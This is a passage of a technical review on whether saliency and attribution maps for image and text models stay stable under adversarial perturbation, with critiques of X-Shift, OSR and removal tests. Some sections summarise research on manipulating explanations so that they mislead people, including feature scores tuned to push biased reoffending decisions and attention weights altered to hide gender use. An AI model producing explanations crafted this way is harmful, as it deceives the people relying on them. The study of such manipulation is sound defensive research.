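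### Attacked patches and smoothed attention

An attack on the prediction can also draw the model's attention. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) reports experiments that corrupted whole patches of an image. Vision transformers largely ignored patches with natural corruption, but adversarial patches attracted attention and caused mistakes. The attention map then shows where the attack is, unlike the VGG16 maps in which Gu and Tresp saw no trace of one. Such a map may be faithful, because the patch did change the output.

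Adversarial training changes how attention maps look. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022), the heads of an ordinary vision transformer (the parallel attention calculations within a layer) mostly produced sparse, similar maps. After adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 4/255, different heads highlighted different parts of the image. This comparison is visual and doesn't measure how much the maps change when the image is perturbed.

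*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) proposes a defence that needs no retraining of the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, as SmoothGrad does, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to clean the noisy image before it reaches the transformer. The cleaning addresses SmoothGrad's problem of giving the network images it no longer recognises, but the resulting map reflects the denoiser and the classifier together. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the experiments and broadly confirmed the gains in robustness, with minor discrepancies.

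### Patch-to-text maps and X-Shift

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class and picks the one whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. A patch-to-text map makes the same comparison for each patch of the picture. If $z_i$ is the vector of patch $i$ and $t$ is the vector of a text such as "bench", both of length 1, the patch's score is $s_i=z_i^\top t$. The map needs no gradient, and it changes with the text.

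In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Babadi and Karimipour attack these maps with a method called X-Shift. The aim is to move the heatmap to an irrelevant region while CLIP keeps its original label. In one example, CLIP still recognises a bench, but the map highlights the wall. For a target text such as "ground", the main part of the loss is

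$$-\frac1K\sum_{i\in\text{top }K}s_i+\frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i\notin\text{top }K}s_i,$$

where $P$ is the number of patches. Minimising it makes the top $K$ patches match the target text better and the others worse. Further terms preserve the label, favour the target text over other texts at each patch, and are meant to sharpen the map.

The signs in the published attack are worth checking before reimplementing it. The sharpening term is the negative entropy of the map, so minimising it spreads the map out. The published algorithm also steps in the direction that raises the total loss, although the attack needs to lower the main term.

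Each step of X-Shift uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which Babadi and Karimipour's threat model grants the attacker. They say that the attack requires no access to the model's parameters or architecture, but in practice an attacker needs either the weights, which are public for CLIP, or a service that returns gradients. X-Shift is therefore much closer to a white-box attack than AttaXAI, which needs only outputs and maps.

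The experiments used three CLIP models and three datasets. The table gives the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, measured as intersection over union (the number of patches in both groups divided by the number in either).

| Dataset | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Flickr30k | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

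This measure is stricter than top-k intersection. An overlap of 0.45 means that 62% of the top patches stayed in the top $k$, and 0.87 means that 93% did. On ImageNet the attack replaced between 29% and 38% of the top patches. On Flickr30k it replaced 7% to 16%, which is a modest shift and doesn't support the paper's conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". Babadi and Karimipour don't state which $k$ they used for the table, so the overlap expected by chance is unknown. They also give no result for random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the search.

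No class probability moved by more than about 0.004 on ImageNet or 0.001 on the other datasets, but changes this small can still alter the predicted label. In a separate comparison on MS-COCO images, the prediction attack FGSM changed the label while moving no probability by more than 0.0014. A likely reason is that the probabilities were computed without CLIP's usual scaling. CLIP normally multiplies the similarities by a learned factor of about 100 before the softmax, but the paper's label-preserving term leaves it out. With 1,000 classes, similarities of 0.30 for the top class and 0.20 for the rest would then give the top class a probability of only about 0.001. The share of images that keep their label would be a better measure. X-Shift did preserve the label in both cases of the MS-COCO comparison.

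In those two cases, the prediction attacks moved the maps even further than X-Shift did, but they had a perturbation budget of 128/255 and changed the label every time. X-Shift's advantage is that it keeps the label with a budget of only 4/255.

The results of removing parts of X-Shift's loss undermine the account of how it works. The overlap was 0.79 with the full loss and 0.82 with the explanation term alone. It was lowest, at 0.72, without the explanation term, although Babadi and Karimipour describe that version as barely altering the map. That version kept the term that favours the target text at each patch, which may have moved the map.

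The altered images also affected other CLIP models. Perturbations made for ViT-B/32 gave overlaps of 0.59 on ViT-B/16 and 0.63 on ViT-L/14, while those made for ViT-L/14 gave an overlap of 0.86 on ViT-B/32.

### Word-level maps

For text, a saliency map scores each word or token. An attacker can't change a word by a small amount such as 8/255, so the budget is usually a number of edits, and an edit can change what the sentence means. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (2022) gives an example in which a synonym dictionary replaced "last", meaning "previous", with "endure". If the map changes after such a substitution, the new map may be correct. In the paper's tests on BERT, a language model from 2018, deleting low-scoring words succeeded in changing the explanation in 32% of cases, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 67%.

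In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay and colleagues (2022) searched for harmful substitutions with TextExplanationFooler, an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. On five text-classification datasets, it changed the explanations more than random substitutions did while keeping the predicted class. They also found substitution rules that altered explanations without any queries to the model during the attack.

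Few papers test large language models, and several recent ones that seem to do so test something else. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses DistilBERT, a small classifier, and judges stability by inspection. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) also uses models from the BERT family. BERT's stability score on one of its test sets fell from 0.110 to 0.095 when film reviews were paraphrased. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) and *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compare maps from different versions of a model on the same text, so they don't measure sensitivity to the input.

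*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests the stability of maps from Phi-3 medium, a model that generates text, in two ways. The first test adds Gaussian noise to the token vectors and records the standard deviation of each token's score. The second rewrites a sentence from active to passive and correlates the rankings of corresponding words. HETA, the method the paper introduces, was the most stable in both tests. However, the first result depends on the scale of the scores, since halving every score halves its standard deviation, and users could not produce this kind of noise by typing.

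*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests how stable maps are when the text is paraphrased. Its method, RISE (unrelated to the image method of that name), gives lower scores to words that repeat information found elsewhere in the text. A paraphrase can change which words are redundant, and therefore how RISE ranks them. The paper describes this lower stability as an acceptable tradeoff. Maps from attention weights kept their rankings better but divided importance among redundant words.

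SHAP-style maps estimate Shapley values, which average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that the rankings from such estimates agree less as texts get longer, with a clear drop by 20 tokens. A prompt for a large language model can be thousands of tokens long, so a repeat run on the unchanged input is even more important.

None of these tests on text-generating models searches for the edit that changes the map most while the output stays the same. Such a test would limit the number of edited words, require the next-token probabilities to stay nearly the same, and compare the result with random edits. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses a suitable control in its study of attention heads in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. It pairs adversarial substitutions with random ones at the same rate, which separates the effect of the search from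 the effect of changing that many words.

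## Judging a claim that an explanation is robust

A changed map can be correct, although most stability tests count it as a failure. For this reason, Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility they found to the network rather than the attribution method. Their suggested defences also change the network or its inputs, for example by encoding pixel values in discrete steps or limiting the network's nonlinearity during training.

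Another of their experiments gives this view some support. Influence functions explain a prediction using training examples instead of pixels. They estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image had counted for more. Ghorbani and colleagues perturbed 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers with ε = 8. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. So fragility is not limited to pixel scores. But influence functions also depend on gradients, so the result doesn't rule out gradient-based methods as the cause.

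The clinician in the pathology example still needs one explanation for two pictures that look the same to her. The gradient can be accurate without answering her question, because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while she is thinking of changes she could see. An engineer debugging the network may want to see a jump between two maps, because it is a real property of the network and smoothing would hide it.

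### A measure that takes the output into account

Kiourti and colleagues try to measure the attribution method separately from the network, by comparing only inputs to which the network gives similar scores. In their definition, $\tilde x$ is similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\|x-\tilde x\|_2\le\rho,$$

where $F_y$ is the raw score of the predicted class. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the maps of $x$ and its similar inputs:

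$$\mathrm{OSR}(x)=\mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big[\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(\tilde x)\|_2\big].$$

A lower value means a more stable map.

To find inputs similar to $x$, they train a separate generative adversarial network for each image. A generator makes images from random numbers, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the "real" images are about 1,500 copies of $x$, so the generator learns to produce near-copies. Two other loss terms control the class score and preserve the label. Training takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray, so testing 1,000 X-rays one after another would take about 50 hours.

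Kiourti and colleagues compared accurate networks with networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. An existing sensitivity measure, which uses nearby training images as neighbours, ranked integrated gradients last on the accurate network and fourth on the other. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both networks for every dataset, which Kiourti and colleagues take as evidence that it measures the methods themselves.

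The order could be constant simply because OSR uses raw distances, which tend to give a method with larger scores a worse result on any network. SmoothGrad benefits from this, because averaging 50 unrelated gradients of equal length gives a vector about one seventh as long. Scaling the maps to the same length before measuring distances would show how much of the ranking remains.

The method also departs from its own definition. The printed loss for the class score is

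$$\mathcal L_y=\begin{cases}|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)-\delta| & \text{if } F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)<\delta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the original score is 12 and δ = 5, the value Kiourti and colleagues use in their examples. A copy that also scores 12 gets a penalty of 5, while a copy that scores 4 gets none, although only the first meets the definition. Kiourti and colleagues report that the generated images stayed within δ, so the other loss terms may have prevented larger drops, or the code may differ from the printed formula. In practice, they also set no limit ρ on the change to the input.

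A difference of 5 is also large. If the other class scores stay fixed, a drop of 5 can lower a probability of 99.9% to about 87%. The definition doesn't restrict the other scores, so the network's full output may change even more. Because OSR is an average over generated images, it is weak evidence about the worst case.

Even if implemented perfectly, controlling for the network's output would not show whether a changed map is due to the attribution method or the network. For the function $\max(x_1,x_2)$, the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) have identical outputs, so they count as similar, but their gradient maps are 1.41 apart. In a linear network, the same attribution method would produce maps with a distance of zero. Controlling for the output is still useful because it rules out one legitimate reason for a changed map, which is a change in the output.

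### Randomising the network

Since a map that never changes passes every stability test, testers also need evidence that the map depends on the network.

Sarpong and Commey describe two such tests, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. The model-randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively through the network. The data-randomisation test uses a network trained on shuffled labels. The map should change substantially in both cases. Guided backpropagation failed both tests, a serious problem for a method that did well in some comparisons of stability under attack.

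A grainy map can pass this test because of its noise alone, as Binder and colleagues found, and a map can fail for a legitimate reason. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with value 0. Gradient × input gives them all a score of zero, whatever the weights. If the maps for two unrelated networks each have their top 10% of pixels scattered at random among the remaining 20%, they will share about half of those top pixels, compared with a tenth if the pixels were scattered across the whole picture. The tester should therefore compare the measured similarity with the similarity that the method and image would produce regardless of the weights.

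Sarpong and Commey regard the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. A map that changes with the weights depends on the network in some way, but it may still mark the wrong features.

### Removing features

Removal tests check whether the highest-scoring features affect the output. The simplest version replaces them with a baseline value, such as black, and measures how far the class score falls. The network may never have seen images with holes in them, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar. Black can also carry meaning, as in Nourelahi and colleagues' example of a matchstick image, where zeroed pixels represent darkness.

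Hooker and colleagues addressed the first difficulty with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). This method removes the top features from all the images, trains a new network on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. It needs a full training run for every share of features removed. It also tests a different network from the one the map explains. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a faithful map marks the first, but the new network can learn to use the second without losing accuracy.

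Removal scores also depend on a network's confidence, which adversarial training lowers. Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score, the area under the probability curve as pixels are removed. They advise against using deletion or insertion scores to compare networks whose confidence differs, which rules out directly comparing a network's scores before and after many kinds of retraining. Comparing each map's score with that of a random pixel ordering on the same network is safer.

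Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels may also exaggerate its conflict with stability. Kiourti and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by removing random sets of pixels and correlating the fall in the network's score with the sum of those pixels' attributions. In a linear network, removing pixel $i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-b_i)$, where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight and $b_i$ is its baseline value. With a black baseline, this equals gradient × input. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both give $w_i$, so they can have low fidelity by this measure even though they report the weights without error.

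Sarpong and Commey also cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing makes a map more stable without increasing its infidelity. They see the real conflict as between describing the function at a single point and describing it over a neighbourhood.

Bastings and colleagues proposed a test for text classifiers that has a known answer, and Sarpong and Commey also describe it. The tester plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and confirms that the trained model uses it. A faithful map should then rank that word near the top. The same test could work for images with a small planted mark, as long as the tester confirms that the network relies on it.

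### One comparison across all the tests

As an illustration, take a row of four pixels, $x=(1.00,\,0.99,\,0.90,\,0.10)$, and a network that computes $\min(x_1,x_2)$. Two ReLUs are enough for this when the inputs are positive:

$$\min(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The score is 0.99, and the gradient is (0, 1, 0, 0), because only increasing the smaller number raises the minimum. A constant map gives every pixel the same score. An edge detector scores each pixel by how much it differs from its left neighbour, which gives (0, 0.01, 0.09, 0.80).

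The stability test swaps the first two values, which changes each by 0.01. The randomisation test replaces the network with one whose gradient has the absolute values (0.4, 0.3, 1.2, 0.5). The removal test sets the highest-scoring pixel to 0, or a random pixel for the constant map, since all its scores are equal.

| Map | Turn after the small change | Turn after randomisation | Fall in score after removal |
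|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0° | 0° | 50% on average |
| Edge detector | 0.7° | 0° | 0% |
| Gradient | 90° | 78° | 100% |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.12, many samples | 5° | 69° | 100% |

The two maps that ignore the network rank highest on stability alone. The edge detector does worse than a random choice in the removal test because it picks a pixel the network doesn't use. It could still convince a viewer, since its highlights follow visible structure in the picture. SmoothGrad does well on all three tests here because it divides the importance almost equally between the two pixels the network needs.

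However, the removal result depends on the function. If the network computed $\max(x_1,x_2)$, removing the gradient's top pixel would lower the score only from 1.00 to 0.99, because the other pixel would then set the maximum. The gradient would look almost as useless as the edge detector, even though it is correct. Removing features in groups as well as singly helps expose such redundancy.

### Whether changed maps change decisions

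Automated tests are weak evidence of how well people use a map. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often had no effect or made it worse. They often raised people's trust without improving their results, and measures of faithfulness usually did not predict how much a map would help. These findings are a reason for caution about the user study by Bhusal and colleagues, whose participants rated maps and chose the most comprehensible one but did not have to use them for a task.

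The strongest evidence that altered scores affect decisions comes from Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They recorded how 272 people combined an AI recommendation with its feature scores in four tasks, two with tables of personal data and two with text. A small neural network trained on these records predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions correctly. Li and Yin then used gradient descent to find feature scores that would push people towards a chosen decision while still adding up in favour of the AI's recommendation.

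In the reoffending task, the manipulated scores were meant to make people predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. New participants saw either the manipulated scores or ordinary explanations from LIME or SHAP, with the same AI recommendations. Across the tasks, the manipulated scores made decisions significantly less fair between groups, and people generally noticed nothing unusual. In a separate test, manipulating the scores for a benign purpose improved decisions in most tasks.

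Li and Yin edited the scores directly, starting from random numbers. An attacker who can only perturb an input has less freedom, because the network still has to produce the map. The experiment therefore shows that false scores can sway people, but not that an explanation attack could produce scores that sway them as much.

The other evidence is less directly about attacks on saliency maps. *When AI Persuades* tests how the framing of written explanations affects people's self-rated trust in wrong answers. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), three people saw a model's guesses about whether a short biography described a physician or a surgeon. After the researchers manipulated the attention weights, none of the three marked any prediction as influenced by gender. They rated the explanations' trustworthiness at 2.67 out of 4, only slightly below their rating of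 the original explanations. But the manipulation changed the model, and three people are too few for a general conclusion.

None of these experiments measures what people decide after seeing the map for a perturbed image. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of pathologists the same slides and labels, showing one group the maps from before an attack and the other the maps from after it, and comparing the biopsy sites they choose.

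### A checklist for robustness claims

The order matters, because a reader who doesn't know what changes the authors allowed cannot interpret their other results.

1. Find the perturbation budget, its norm and the scale of the pixel values.
2. Check what had to stay the same. An unchanged label is a weak condition, so look for the change in the class scores or probabilities and the share of inputs that the authors discarded.
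3. Judge the strength of the attack. It should beat random noise of the same size, and extra steps or new starting points should not make it much stronger. If the authors tested only noise, the claim covers only noise.
4. Make sure that the attacker knew the defence and attacked the map that users will see. An attack on the ordinary gradient says little about a smoothed map.
5. Look for randomisation and removal tests of the defended map, with a constant map or a random ordering for comparison.
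6. Check the accuracy of the network after the defence. Replacing activation functions made one ResNet's maps almost motionless but left it guessing. In the networks that Nourelahi and colleagues tested, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 56%, while training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images kept it at 77%.
7. Ask for the spread across inputs, because a low average can hide a few maps that turn a long way. The worst tenth of the inputs, or the share of maps that moved past a stated limit, would reveal them.

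Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist in July 2026 for a different purpose, to let others reproduce and interpret an attribution. It covers details assumed in the list above, including the output being explained, the baseline, how the features were grouped and displayed, and the random seeds. Its eighth item requires a randomisation test, and its ninth requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability.

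No item on the checklist requires an attack budget or an attacker who knows the defence, so a study could satisfy it by testing only random noise. One of its two worked examples reports a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02, without stating the norm, the scaling of the maps or the method used to find the maximum. The other reports infidelity but no stability measure, although the ninth item requires both. Adding the budget, the norm and the search method to the ninth item would allow the two lists to be used together.
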